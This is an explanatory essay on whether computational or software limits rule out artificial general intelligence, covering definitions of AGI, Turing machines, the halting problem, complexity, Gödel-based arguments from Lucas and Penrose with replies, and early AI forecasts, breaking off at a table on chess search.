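# Whether software limits rule out artificial general intelligence, and what its long absence shows

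## What the claim says and the terms it uses

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is an AI system with roughly the breadth of human cognitive ability. The physicist Mark Gubrud used the phrase in a 1997 paper, and Shane Legg, later a founder of the AI company DeepMind, hit on it independently in 2001, according to Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*. A common position on AGI has two parts:

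1. Nothing known about computation or software forbids AGI.
2. Nobody has demonstrated AGI, that is, shown publicly that one system meets a stated standard of general intelligence.

The position has no single author or standard wording. Neither of its two parts follows from the other. Nobody has built a perpetual-motion machine or a bridge across the Atlantic, but thermodynamics rules out the machine, while the main obstacle to the bridge is cost. So the absence of something can't, by itself, show whether it is impossible. The two parts are, however, logically connected in one way. If somebody demonstrated AGI, that would show that no genuine limit rules it out, and that every supposed proof of its impossibility contains a mistake.

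The second part is now openly disputed. In September 2026, Jensen Huang, who runs the chipmaker Nvidia, and Greg Brockman, the president of OpenAI, said that AGI had arrived. *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (AGI Society, 2026) notes that neither gave a definition or a test. Whether they are right depends heavily on what "AGI" means.

### Narrow and general systems

A narrow system performs well only on the task or family of tasks that its makers built or trained it for. AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat the world's best players at the board game Go, is a clear example. Bennett (2025) explains in *What the F\*ck Is Artificial General Intelligence?* that it combines a search procedure, which explores possible sequences of moves, with neural networks that estimate how likely a sequence is to win. Both parts work only on Go, so AlphaGo could not summarise a letter.

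A general system can handle many different tasks, including some that nobody prepared it for. Humans are the only existing example, according to Hendrycks, Song and colleagues in *A Definition of AGI* (2025). Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a vice president at Google, counts even the first large language models, programs that learn by predicting the next word of a text, because people could ask them for an open-ended range of things. Those models were barely articulate, but Musser points out in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent* (2026) that generality and level of ability are separate dimensions. A pocket calculator is superhuman at a narrow task, while an early language model is general but weak. Definitions of AGI differ partly in how much generality and ability they require.

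### Three definitions of AGI

OpenAI's charter, published in April 2018, defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Under this definition, a system qualifies by its output, regardless of how it acquired its skills or how much data it used. The word "most" means that a system could qualify even if humans still did some valuable work better. However, much valuable work is physical, and the charter leaves unclear whether a system without a body could qualify. Altman (2026), in *Our principles*, restated the company's mission without a new definition, so the 2018 wording is still the one to use.

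ARC Prize, an organisation that runs a series of puzzle tests called ARC-AGI, uses a different definition. Its *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (2026) defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. Under this definition, how many skills a system already has matters little. The latest test in the series puts the player in an unfamiliar turn-based game without instructions, and the testers compare the number of actions the player takes on each level with the median for people who completed it. A system that had mastered every office job by studying billions of examples of each might satisfy OpenAI's charter but not ARC Prize's definition, because no human needs that many examples. A system that knew little but learned new trades as quickly as an apprentice would have the opposite result. ARC Prize does not treat even a perfect score on its test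 as proof of AGI, because the games have fixed rules and closed goals.

The remaining definition is about breadth. For Hendrycks and colleagues, an AGI matches or exceeds "the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult". They take their list of abilities from Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a map of human cognition that psychologists drew up from a century of test results, and divide general intelligence into ten components:

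- general knowledge
- reading and writing
- mathematics
- on-the-spot reasoning
- working memory
- long-term memory storage
- long-term memory retrieval
- visual processing
- auditory processing
- speed

Each component makes up 10% of the score, and only a score of 100% counts as AGI. A system with perfect marks on nine components and zero on the tenth would score 90% and would not qualify. The test does not cover physical skills.

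Burnell and colleagues, writing for Google DeepMind, also count ten faculties, but their list differs and includes attention, metacognition (knowledge and control of one's own thinking) and social cognition. They propose comparing a system with a representative sample of adults who have finished secondary school, and reporting its percentile on each faculty instead of a single total. A system above the median on all ten would match at least half the sample on each. "Human level" can mean this or the higher bar of matching nearly anyone.

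A system can meet one of these definitions and fail another. OpenAI's definition, for example, requires autonomy. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), which sorts definitions of AGI into families, notes that the breadth definition leaves out autonomous agency and does not settle whether a system may wait for a person to prompt it. A model that answered every question superbly but never began anything by itself might therefore meet the breadth definition and fail OpenAI's.

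Some researchers reject the human yardstick. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026) argues that human cognition "is not general in any meaningful way" and proposes measuring the speed of adaptation to new tasks. The objection is fair as a point about the word "general", since people are good at the tasks their lives have demanded and poor at many others. It is less of a problem for the two-part claim, which concerns human breadth. If "general" meant excellent at every conceivable task, AGI might well be impossible with finite resources, but humans would not be general either.

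A modern AI product consists of a model and a harness, the software around the model that supplies memory, tools and instructions. Burnell and colleagues prefer to test the two together. They admit the awkward consequence that the same model gains or loses intelligence when its harness changes, as if a person became more intelligent when handed a calculator. Bennett extends the point to hardware and environment. If the software is f₁, the hardware that runs it is f₂, and the environment, including the people who judge the result, is f₃, then success depends on f₃(f₂(f₁)). A change in f₂ or f₃ can therefore alter the outcome while the software stays the same. He concludes that claims about intelligence based on f₁ alone are pointless. Even if that conclusion is too strong, proving a software barrier, a limit on what a program can do however good the hardware, requires showing that the program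 fails on every possible machine. Failure on the machines available at the time is much weaker evidence.

### Programs, Turing machines and hard problems

A program is a finite list of exact instructions. In 1936 the mathematician Alan Turing described an abstract device, now called a Turing machine, to study what programs can do in general. It has a tape of squares, each with room for one symbol, a head that reads one square at a time, and a finite number of internal states. For a given state and symbol, each rule specifies which symbol to write, whether to move one square left or right, and which state to enter next. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Turing Machines* includes a small example with two states. In the first state, the machine writes 0, moves right and switches to the second. In the second, it writes 1, moves right and switches back. If it starts on a blank tape, it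 prints 0, 1, 0, 1 and so on for ever. Somewhat longer lists of rules can add numbers.

Turing gave his machines an endless tape and unlimited time, so that no function would count as uncomputable merely because a machine ran out of memory or time. Therefore, if the Turing machine is a fair model of a computer, no computer that anyone could build can compute something that Turing machines provably cannot. For example, no Turing machine can determine, for every Turing machine, whether that machine will ever print a 0.

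The Church-Turing thesis, which Turing and the logician Alonzo Church reached separately in the 1930s, is the claim that a Turing machine can carry out every effective method. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Church-Turing Thesis* defines an effective method as a finite set of exact instructions that yields its result in finitely many steps and that a person could follow with paper and pencil, using no insight or ingenuity. The main evidence for the thesis is that logicians have tried to make this idea exact in many different ways, and every attempt has picked out the same set of functions. Whether the thesis can be proved is disputed, because the idea of an effective method is informal. Turing thought it could not be proved, but the philosopher Saul Kripke thought it could.

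The thesis is about what a clerk can do by rote. It does not imply that a Turing machine can imitate any machine or any physical system, such as a brain. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists well-known writers, including the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who credited Turing with something close to that larger result. The argument that a computer could do whatever a brain does because brains obey physical law needs a further premise about physics.

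Many computable problems cannot be solved in practice because the resources they require grow too quickly with the size of the input. Aaronson (2011), in *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity*, argues that this bears on philosophical questions, including the debate over machine minds. One computable problem of this kind is deciding whether some selection from a list of whole numbers adds up to a given target. A list of n numbers has 2ⁿ possible selections. For 20 numbers that is about a million. For 100 it is about 10³⁰, and a machine that tried a billion billion selections a second would need some 40,000 years to try them all. Problems whose demands grow in this way are called intractable, and the limit applies to brains too. According to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, such growth soon exceeds any resources that a brain, or the whole history of evolution,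 could plausibly have had.

Yet a proposed selection is easy to check by adding it up. NP is the class of yes-or-no problems for which a fast program can check the evidence for a "yes", and P is the class of those that a fast program can solve outright. A program is "fast" if its number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. An NP-hard problem is at least as hard as every problem in NP, in the sense that a fast program can translate any NP problem into it. A fast solution to one NP-hard problem would therefore give fast solutions to every problem in NP. The problem of the list and the target is NP-hard. Most specialists believe that it has no fast solution, which amounts to believing that P and NP are different classes, but nobody has proved this.

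NP-hardness is also a fact about the worst case, the hardest instance of a problem. *Computational Complexity for Physicists* (2002) calls this a "pessimistic attitude", since the worst instance often differs considerably from the typical one. When the numbers on the list are small, for example, a program can keep a table of the totals reached so far and finish quickly. If some part of human thinking were proved NP-hard, and P and NP differ, then no program could do it quickly and perfectly on every input, but there is little reason to think that people can either.

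### Five kinds of sceptical argument

Sceptics about AI have drawn on all of these ideas, often without naming them. *Taxonomizing Arguments for Language Model Skepticism* (Guerzhoy, 2026) groups their arguments by the kind of limit each one would need.

1. The task is uncomputable, so no program could do it in any amount of time. The physicist Roger Penrose's argument from Gödel's incompleteness theorems belongs here.
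2. The task is computable but intractable. The philosopher Jerry Fodor held that human-level thinking requires a solution to the frame problem, roughly the problem of working out what a given change leaves unchanged, and in its general form that problem is intractable.
3. A program could do the task, but the system cannot learn it from a feasible amount of data. Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks, maintains that language models lack a world model, an internal representation of how things behave. A large enough network could in principle contain one, so Guerzhoy takes the real doubt to be whether text can teach it.
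4. The system cannot represent the solution, whatever its training. The linguist Emily Bender and her colleagues called language models "stochastic parrots", which Guerzhoy reads as a comparison with n-gram models. These predict each word from a fixed number of preceding words, and they cannot add two whole numbers of arbitrary length.
5. The argument alleges a category error: the task is not a computational process at all, so it makes no sense to speak of a program performing it. Bender and Alexander Koller argued along these lines that training on the form of language alone cannot "in principle lead to learning of meaning".

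For the first two kinds, Guerzhoy distinguishes the claim that something is intractable, which needs a proof, from the claim that it may be intractable, which is a conjecture. He treats Fodor's claim as a conjecture because Fodor did not claim that people always solve the exact frame problem.

Guerzhoy designed the scheme for language models and producing human-level language, but it extends easily to AI in general. Uncomputability and intractability already apply to every ordinary computer. Arguments about learning and representation are each about a particular kind of system, so anyone using them has to specify which kind.

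His main finding is that surprisingly many of these arguments are about learnability, even when they seem to claim something stronger. For example, Bender and Koller reported in 2020 that GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, could not complete the phrase "Three plus five equals", and they judged the task to be beyond any pure language model. That sounds like a claim about what such models could ever represent, but GPT-3, a larger model of the same general type, later managed the task.

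This finding partly results from how Guerzhoy classifies objections. When a sceptic says that a model lacks some mechanism, Guerzhoy classifies the objection as one about learnability by default, because neural networks can represent a very wide range of mechanisms if they are large enough. A sceptic might reply that "large enough" could mean larger than anyone will ever build. Still, the pattern is real, and it matters because what a system can learn depends on its inductive bias (the assumptions that make it prefer some patterns over others), its data and its computing power, all of which engineers can change. The formal proof of intractability that Iris van Rooij and colleagues published in 2024 also concerns learnability, and Guerzhoy disputes that it establishes its headline claim.

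Arguments from intractability and from learnability usually assume that P and NP differ, or something close to it. Guerzhoy thinks this puts sceptics who believe minds are wholly physical in a difficult position. The Earth is a physical system, and it produced creatures that use language. If producing them is an intractable problem, then either P equals NP or something exponentially unlikely happened here. Alternatively, the general problem could be intractable but evolution faced an easier instance of it. The sceptic's mathematics would then hold, but the conclusion would not follow, because engineers might also be facing an easier instance.

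How much a limit threatens the first part of the two-part claim depends on its scope. A proof of uncomputability would apply to all software, present and future. The failure of n-gram models at addition applies only to those models, since even a pocket calculator can add. Other limits reflect only what people currently know how to build. For decades nobody knew how to write a program that could beat a Go champion, but AlphaGo eventually beat one. A category error is harder to classify this way. If Bender and Koller were right about meaning, a system might still outperform people at most paid work, and so count as AGI by OpenAI's definition, without understanding language.

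One kind of limit is easily mistaken for another. The psychologist Gary Marcus argues that language models cannot reason with symbols. This is a claim about representation if it refers to current designs, but an unproven claim of intractability if it refers to every neural network at any scale. Guerzhoy puts such cases in a separate category, for arguments that appear to describe a temporary weakness but would, if correct, establish a fundamental limit not yet known to hold. He also does not expect a formal proof any time soon that a human-level language system is possible. If anyone ever demonstrates such a system, he thinks, they will probably do so before anyone proves it possible.

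## Turing's universal machine and the argument from Gödel, 1936 to 1996

### One machine for every program

An ordinary Turing machine follows one fixed list of rules, so a machine that prints 0, 1, 0, 1 can do nothing else. In *On Computable Numbers, with an Application to the Entscheidungsproblem*, Turing (1936) also described a machine that can do the work of any other. He first showed how to write a machine's rules as a string of letters, and then as a whole number. The rules for one version of the machine that prints 0, 1, 0, 1 become a 47-digit number beginning 31332531.

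The universal machine starts with such a description on its tape. Next to the description, it keeps a record of the symbols on the imitated machine's tape, the position of that machine's head and its current state. It repeatedly looks up the current state and symbol in the record, finds the matching rule in the description, writes out the new record that results, and prints any digit that the imitated machine would have printed. To imitate a different machine, it needs only a different description, with no change to its own rules.

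*Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (Turing, 1950) explains why universal machines matter for machine intelligence. Speed aside, nobody has to design a new machine for each task, because one digital computer with a suitable program can do them all. So whether a machine could think, or at least behave as if it did, became a question about programs. Turing asked whether one particular computer, with enough storage, enough speed and the right program, could do well in the imitation game, in which an interrogator exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine and tries to tell which is which.

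Universality does not guarantee that the right program exists. It also applies only to machines that move between distinct states. Turing accepted that the nervous system is not such a machine, but he thought a computer could still give the right sort of answers.

### What the halting problem limits

In 1936 Turing proved that no machine can determine, for every machine, whether that machine will print infinitely many digits, or whether it will ever print a given symbol. Textbooks usually credit him with proving that the halting problem is unsolvable, meaning that no program can determine, for every program and input, whether the program will eventually stop. Hamkins and Nenu (2024), in *Did Turing prove the undecidability of the halting problem?*, point out that the word "halt" does not appear in his paper, and that he meant his machines to run for ever. They think it reasonable to give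 him qualified credit, because the question about a given symbol is easy to translate into the halting problem. The logician Stephen Kleene published the halting version in 1952, and Martin Davis named it in 1958.

The usual modern proof starts by assuming that some program H solves the halting problem. A programmer could then use H to write a program q, which takes the text of any program p as input and uses H to find out whether p would halt if given its own text. If p would halt, q goes into an endless loop, and otherwise q stops. When q is run on its own text, it therefore halts if and only if it does not halt. This is a contradiction, so H cannot exist.

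This rules out a single program that is right about every case. It does not prevent programs from being right about a great many cases, and Turing noted that one machine may be able to answer a question that another cannot. The proof also does not show that people have an ability that machines lack. Hamkins and Nenu describe a program that searches for twin primes (pairs of prime numbers that differ by 2) and prints a digit whenever it finds another pair. Whether it will print digits for ever depends on whether there are infinitely many such pairs, which mathematicians had not settled when Hamkins and Nenu wrote. The halting problem would rule out AGI only if general intelligence required the ability to answer every question of this kind, and there is no evidence that humans have that ability.

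### Lovelace's objection and the forecast for 2000

In 1842 Ada Lovelace wrote about the Analytical Engine, a mechanical computer that Charles Babbage designed but never completed. She held that it "has no pretensions to originate anything" and could do only what people knew how to order it to perform. Turing replied that the evidence available to her gave her no reason to expect more, but did not show that the Engine was incapable of more. The Engine was a universal machine, so with enough storage and speed it could imitate any machine with distinct states, including any that could learn or think for itself.

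Another version of the objection is that a machine can never surprise us. Turing answered that machines surprised him frequently. He thought the objection rested on the mistaken assumption that anyone who knows a fact immediately knows everything that follows from it. He had written a small program for the Manchester computer that answered any sixteen-digit number with another number, and he defied anyone to predict from its past replies how it would answer a new one.

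Turing's most important reply was about learning. He estimated that sixty programmers might write a program for the imitation game in fifty years, if they threw nothing away, and he wanted a faster method. He proposed writing a program to simulate a child's mind and then educating it, partly with rewards and punishments. He expected that the teacher would often know very little about what was happening inside the pupil. Modern neural networks are closer to this proposal than to Lovelace's description, because engineers specify how a network learns but do not write out the resulting behaviour.

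Turing also predicted that in about fifty years, computers with a storage capacity of about 10⁹ binary digits would play the imitation game so well that an average interrogator would have no more than a 70% chance of making the right identification after five minutes. He expected that by the end of the century people would speak of machines thinking without expecting anyone to contradict them. He based the storage figure on estimates that the brain holds between 10¹⁰ and 10¹⁵ binary digits, and he believed that higher thinking uses only a small part of that capacity. He admitted that he had no very convincing positive arguments for his view. By 2000 a home computer could hold 10⁹ binary digits in its working memory, but no program played the game that well. Even success would have shown much less than AGI under any of the current definitions, because five minutes of conversation tests few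 abilities in any depth.

### Gödel's theorem and Lucas's argument

Turing also replied to what he called the mathematical objection, which draws on a theorem about formal systems that the logician Kurt Gödel published in 1931. A formal system consists of axioms and rules of inference exact enough for a machine to check any proof. A standard example is Peano arithmetic (PA), a set of axioms for the whole numbers. A formal system is consistent if it never proves both a statement and its negation.

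Gödel numbered formulas and proofs so that claims about what a system can prove become claims about whole numbers. The logician Solomon Feferman, in *Penrose's Gödelian argument* (1995), gives the exact results for any formal system F that includes Peano arithmetic (PA). Gödel's method produces a sentence G(F) that is equivalent to the claim that F contains no proof of G(F). According to the first incompleteness theorem, if F is consistent, then G(F) is true but F cannot prove it. A proof of G(F) would be a counterexample to G(F), which F could confirm by simple arithmetic, so F would prove both G(F) and its negation. A consistent F therefore contains no proof of G(F), which makes G(F) true.

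Let Con(F) be the sentence that F is consistent, or more exactly that F contains no proof of 0 = 1. PA can prove that Con(F) and G(F) are equivalent, so a consistent F cannot prove Con(F) either. This is the second incompleteness theorem. These results depend on F being consistent, because an inconsistent F proves every sentence, including G(F), which is then false.

The Oxford philosopher John Lucas concluded that minds are not machines. The argument in *Minds, Machines and Goedel* (Lucas, 1961) runs as follows:

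1. A machine has a finite number of types of operation and a finite number of initial assumptions. What it can produce as true therefore corresponds to what some formal system F can prove.
2. A machine that models the mind must be consistent and able to do arithmetic, so Gödel's theorem applies to F.
3. The machine cannot produce G(F) as true.
4. A person can follow Gödel's reasoning and see that G(F) is true.
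5. Therefore the machine is not an adequate model of the person's mind, and the same reasoning works against any other machine.

Lucas compared the dispute to a game. The mechanist, who thinks the mind is a machine, goes first and must name one definite machine. Lucas then finds its Gödel sentence. If the mechanist adds that sentence as a new axiom, the enlarged machine has a new Gödel sentence. The mechanist might instead add a routine that produces Gödel sentences endlessly, but the routine is a finite rule, so the result is still a formal system with its own Gödel sentence.

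The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Lucas-Penrose Argument about Gödel's Theorem* notes that, if Lucas is right, no machine could have the same cognitive abilities as humans, even in principle. How much this would matter for AGI depends on how AGI is defined. Lucas allowed that machines might one day simulate any particular piece of mental behaviour and outdo people in nearly every respect. Such machines could satisfy OpenAI's definition, because recognising one's own Gödel sentence is not economically valuable work. They would more clearly fail a definition that required every skill a human can acquire.

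### A machine that "sees" a Gödel sentence

Step 4 is the doubtful part of Lucas's argument, and a small example shows why. Let machine M prove the theorems of PA. Let machine N have the same axioms and rules, plus Con(PA) as one additional axiom. N can now reason like this:

1. If PA is consistent, then G(PA) is true. (PA itself can prove this.)
2. PA is consistent. (This is N's additional axiom.)
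3. Therefore G(PA) is true.

If PA is consistent, M can never prove G(PA), but N proves it in a few lines. N can do this because it assumes Con(PA), not because it has special insight into numbers, and M can prove everything else in the argument. N cannot prove its own Gödel sentence, G(N), but a third machine that assumes Con(N) can prove it in the same way.

A person who looks at M and declares G(PA) true does what N does. The person can prove that if PA is consistent, then G(PA) is true, and then relies on a belief that PA is consistent. That belief is very reasonable for PA, but Lucas needs people to be able to recognise the consistency of any machine offered as a model of their own minds, and such a machine might be as complicated as a brain.

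Trust in a formal system can also be mistaken. Naive set theory, which treats more or less any describable collection as a set, seemed obviously correct until mathematicians found contradictions in it. Anyone who had trusted it and declared its Gödel sentence true would have been wrong. Even when a system is consistent, adding an axiom that says so can produce a contradiction. Feferman's example is PA with the added axiom that PA is inconsistent. If PA is consistent, this larger system is consistent too, by the second incompleteness theorem. Adding the statement that the larger system is consistent produces a contradiction, because that statement implies that PA is consistent, which the earlier axiom denies.

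### The replies of Putnam and Turing

The philosopher Hilary Putnam objected in 1995 that a program capturing human reasoning might be too long for any human to survey. We could not then prove the program consistent, but neither could a consistent machine running it, so our failure would not distinguish us from the machine.

Lucas had already considered whether people can know that they are consistent. Putnam had suggested to him in conversation that people might be inconsistent machines, which Gödel's theorem does not restrict. Lucas replied that an inconsistent system can prove anything, whereas people reject most statements and withdraw one of two claims when they notice a contradiction. He considered people fallible but not fundamentally inconsistent. He also argued that a mind may properly assert its own consistency on informal grounds, and must assume it for thought to be possible.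 This is a sensible description of how people reason, but it does not give them an advantage over N, which also relies on an assumption it cannot prove.

Turing answered differently, observing that nobody had proved that the human intellect is free of such limits. He added that people often give wrong answers themselves, so they should not be too pleased when a machine does, and that a person who outwits one machine has not outwitted all machines at once. Lucas thought this missed the point, because the question was whether minds and machines are the same, not which are superior, and one reliable difference would be enough to show that they are not the same.

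But the comment about wrong answers leads to a stronger reply. Turing distinguished errors of functioning, such as an electrical fault, from errors of conclusion. A computer in perfect working order can reach a false conclusion if, for example, its program generalises from experience. Turing expected learning machines to make errors of conclusion. In 1947 he told the London Mathematical Society that "if a machine is expected to be infallible, it cannot also be intelligent", according to Today in Science History's *Alan M. Turing Quotes*. Gödel's theorem does not prevent a program from guessing, even from guessing correctly that its own Gödel sentence is true.

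The logician Hartley Rogers proposed a machine of roughly this kind, which would adopt unproved statements provisionally and drop them if they led to contradictions. Lucas answered that such a machine must proceed either at random, and so unintelligently, or by definite rules, in which case Gödel's method would apply to the rules. But Gödel's method may not apply even if the rules are definite. As Lucas acknowledges in a footnote, Gödel's proof requires a set of formulas that a program can list. A program can list everything Rogers's machine ever asserts, including its mistakes, but there may be no program that lists only the statements the machine will never withdraw.

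Lucas accepted that a sufficiently complicated system of valves and relays might start doing intelligent things that nobody could predict from its parts, and said that its makers would then have created a mind. In his view, however, the system would no longer count as a machine "within the meaning of the act". His concession does not cover software on a digital computer, which remains a Turing machine however complicated it becomes.

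### Penrose's versions

The physicist Roger Penrose revived the argument in *The Emperor's New Mind* (1989). He agreed that if mathematicians followed a program, it would have to be too complicated for them to check. But he argued that mathematicians break each proof into steps that anyone can see to be correct, rather than accepting results on the authority of obscure rules, and concluded that they are not following such a program. This doesn't follow, because a brain could run on an extremely complicated program and still produce proofs whose individual steps are simple.

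In *Shadows of the Mind* (1994), Penrose stated the theorem in terms of halting. All programs are numbered, and Cₖ(n) is the computation that program k performs on the number n. Suppose that A is a method of recognising computations that never halt. It may miss some, but it is reliable, so whenever A halts on the pair (q, n), C_q(n) never halts. If A is given the pair (n, n), its computation depends only on n, so it is the same as Cₖ(n) for some program k. When n equals k, A's computation on (k, k) is therefore Cₖ(k). If it halted, A's reliability would imply that it never halts, which is a contradiction. We have therefore worked out that Cₖ(k) never halts, but A cannot identify it as such, because A would have to halt to do so.

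Penrose inferred from this that mathematicians do not discover truths by using an algorithm they can know to be sound, meaning one that never leads to a falsehood. The philosopher David Chalmers (1995), in *Minds, Machines, and Mathematics*, accepts this conclusion but thinks it poses no threat to AI, because people might follow a sound algorithm without being able to tell that it is sound.

Penrose tried to close this gap by arguing that people could break any such algorithm into axioms and rules and check each one. Chalmers replied that the algorithm might simulate a whole brain and contain nothing that looks like an axiom. Logicians can convert any such program into a system of axioms and rules, but the rules may be as complicated as the program.

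Penrose (1996), answering his critics in the journal *Psyche*, agreed that an algorithm of this kind was logically possible but called it very far-fetched. It would have to deal correctly with subtle mathematical questions that had no bearing on our ancestors' survival, so he doubted that natural selection could have produced it. He found it more plausible that evolution had favoured a general capacity for understanding, which he took to be non-computational. But evolution could also have favoured a general capacity that is computational, so the argument from natural selection counts only against a specialised algorithm for advanced mathematics.

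To people who hope to build intelligent machines, he also replied that even if nobody can understand the finished program, its makers can know the procedures that produced it, including any training or artificial evolution. He tried to derive a contradiction from those procedures. However, the makers could know how a system learned without knowing that its conclusions are always true.

### Penrose's new argument and Chalmers's objection

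Chalmers was more impressed by another argument in *Shadows of the Mind*, one that most reviewers had overlooked. Suppose that I am F, meaning that the formal system F captures all my mathematical reasoning. I know that I am sound, so if I am F, then F is sound, and no one has to examine F to establish this. Let F′ be F together with the statement "I am F". If I am F, then F′ is also sound, so its Gödel sentence G(F′) is true. But F′ cannot prove G(F′), even though it should capture everything I can work out by assuming that I am F. This is a contradiction, so I am not F, whichever formal system F is.

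Chalmers, drawing on a suggestion by Daryl McCullough, locates the error in the premise "I know that I am sound". He shows that this premise leads to a contradiction even if the reasoner is not a computer. He assumes that the reasoner can do ordinary arithmetic and logic and is aware of its own beliefs. If B(X) means "I believe X", Gödel's method gives a sentence G that is equivalent to not-B(G), or "I do not believe G".

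1. Suppose that I believe G. Then I also believe the equivalent statement, "I do not believe G". Since I am aware of my beliefs, I believe "I believe G" as well. So I believe a contradiction.
2. I can follow step 1, so I know that if B(G) is true, my beliefs are inconsistent.
3. I am certain that my beliefs are consistent. I conclude that I do not believe G.
4. But "I do not believe G" is equivalent to G. So I now believe G, and by step 1 my beliefs are inconsistent.

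The contradiction arises even without the assumption that I am F, so Penrose cannot refute that assumption with a similar contradiction. Chalmers concludes that we may well be sound but cannot know it with complete certainty.

Penrose responded by considering only claims that a particular computation never halts, which he called P-sentences. He imagined a reasoner that asserts a P-sentence if and only if the sentence is true. This reasoner can consistently believe in its own soundness, because Chalmers's sentence G is not a P-sentence in this case, so the reasoner may not assert it. No computer could be such a reasoner, since it would have to solve the halting problem.

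This shows that trust in oneself is not always contradictory, but Penrose's example works because the reasoner is non-computational. If a program generates the reasoner's assertions, then "I do not believe G" amounts to the claim that a certain search never halts, so G is a P-sentence and the contradiction returns. Even with the restriction, then, one cannot hold both that mathematicians know with certainty that they are sound and that their reasoning is computational. Penrose gives up the second belief. Someone who thinks that the mind is computational can give up the first instead, and Gödel's theorem does not show that this is wrong.

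Penrose thought that giving up the claim that mathematicians can know their methods are sound would seriously undermine science, which depends on mathematics. He accepted that mathematicians make mistakes, but argued that they can correct them by reference to an ideal standard, and he doubted that merely computational beings could have access to one. Yet people can rely on mathematics without being certain that their methods are sound. They check proofs, compare results and revise their axioms when they find a contradiction, and a program can do the same.

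Feferman agreed with Penrose's conclusion. He considered a computational model of the mind extremely implausible, but said the argument from Gödel did nothing to support this opinion. He also found several technical errors in the book, most of them about a stronger form of consistency than the argument needed. Penrose accepted the corrections, and Feferman did not think the errors alone undermined the case.

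In a 1951 lecture, Gödel drew a more cautious conclusion than Penrose did. He held that either the human mind infinitely surpasses any finite machine, or there are problems about whole-number equations that are absolutely unsolvable, but he did not claim that the theorem shows which is true. Krajewski (2020) rejects the arguments of Lucas and Penrose but accepts a more modest consequence of Gödel's theorems, that we cannot prove our own consistency.

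### What physics would have to be like

If human reasoning is non-computational and brains obey physical laws, then some of those laws must be non-computational. Penrose therefore needs a physical process whose outcomes follow a definite pattern that no program can reproduce. Randomness would not be enough, because a computer can imitate a random process by drawing random numbers with the same probabilities.

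He expected to find it in a future theory that combines quantum mechanics with Einstein's theory of gravity. In quantum mechanics, a system can be in a superposition, a combination of several possible states. Penrose proposed that gravity makes large superpositions unstable, so that each eventually collapses into one of its states, and that the selection of that state is non-computable. With the anaesthetist Stuart Hameroff, he suggested that this happens in microtubules, tiny protein tubes inside cells. The selections would have to alter the connections between thousands of neurons in a coordinated way.

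Penrose acknowledged that nobody had found the theory and that his reasons for expecting it to be non-computable were far from conclusive. He also agreed that it was hard to see how the necessary quantum states could survive in microtubules, and harder still how they could extend from one neuron to another. No single experiment could show that nature is non-computable. Scientists would have to test a theory in other ways and then infer that its non-computable features are real, much as they once inferred from the success of Newton's theory that nature is deterministic.

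Penrose accepted that, by his own reasoning, the missing physical theory would have to go beyond even oracle machines. These are imaginary machines, studied by logicians, that can consult an "oracle", a device that solves the halting problem for ordinary programs. Gödel's method applies to these machines too, and to machines with more powerful oracles. If the argument shows that people are not computers, it also shows that they are not oracle machines of these kinds.

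If such physics existed and brains used it, no program on a digital computer could fully match human mathematical understanding. This software barrier would not necessarily prevent other kinds of artificial intelligence, because engineers who understood the physics might be able to build devices that used it.

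## Early programs, failed forecasts and the first technical obstacles, 1956 to 1993

While philosophers argued about what Gödel's theorem rules out, researchers were testing what computers could do. In August 1955 John McCarthy, Marvin Minsky, Nathaniel Rochester and Claude Shannon sought funding for a summer workshop at Dartmouth College. Many people regard the workshop, held in 1956, as the start of AI as a field. *A Proposal for the Dartmouth Summer Research Project on Artificial Intelligence* (1955) rests on the conjecture that people can describe every feature of intelligence precisely enough for a machine to simulate it. The four wanted machines to use language, form concepts, solve problems that only humans could then solve, and improve themselves. They expected "a significant advance" on at least one of these goals in a single summer. They did not promise AGI in that time, but bolder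 forecasts soon followed.

### Forecasts with deadlines

On 14 November 1957 Herbert Simon gave a talk that he had prepared with Allen Newell. Their program, the Logic Theorist, had recently proved 38 of 52 theorems from *Principia Mathematica*, a famous treatise on logic. In the published version, *Heuristic Problem Solving* (Simon and Newell, 1958), they predicted that within ten years:

1. A computer would be the world chess champion, unless the rules barred it from competing.
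2. A computer would discover and prove an important new mathematical theorem.
3. A computer would write music that critics accepted as having considerable aesthetic value.
4. Most theories in psychology would take the form of computer programs, or of statements about such programs.

They added that "in a visible future" machines would handle the same range of problems as the human mind. This is close to the breadth definition of AGI, but they gave no date. Conversable Economist's *1957 when machines that think learn and create arrived* (2020) points out that they also admitted computers had so far dealt mainly with well-structured problems.

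In 1965 Simon wrote that machines would be capable "within twenty years, of doing any work" that a man can do. In 1967 Minsky wrote that "within a generation" the problem of creating artificial intelligence would be "substantially solved", which puts his deadline in the 1990s. But in 1982 he told a reporter that the problem was "one of the hardest science has ever undertaken", as quoted in the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus's *What Computers Still Can't Do* (1992).

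The chess forecast came true in 1997, thirty years late, when IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov. In 1960 Newell and Simon's chess program had lost to a ten-year-old beginner. Progress in proving theorems was also easy to exaggerate. *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence* (Dreyfus, 1965) describes a reviewer who praised a program for finding a proof that the greatest mathematicians had missed for 2,000 years. The proof showed that an isosceles triangle has two equal angles, and Pappus had already found it in about 300 AD.

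In *Review of "Artificial Intelligence"*, McCarthy explained some of the failed forecasts. Every so often, he wrote, somebody invents a scheme that is supposed to handle any problem once the machine has the relevant knowledge. One example was the General Problem Solver, which Newell and Simon developed with Cliff Shaw. It compares the present situation with the goal and chooses an action that would reduce the difference. If that action is not yet possible, making it possible becomes a new goal. This works well on puzzles, and its inventors published forecasts with dates because they believed it would work on everything. Since those forecasts depended on one method being general, their failure is good evidence against the method and the forecasters' judgement, but weak evidence that AGI is impossible.

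### Combinatorial explosion and the Lighthill report

Many early programs solved problems by searching through possible sequences of actions. A chess player has roughly 35 legal moves in a typical position, and the opponent has about 35 replies to each. If a program looks d moves ahead, counting each side's moves separately, it has to consider about 35ᵈ final positions.

| Moves ahead | Final positions |
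|---|---|
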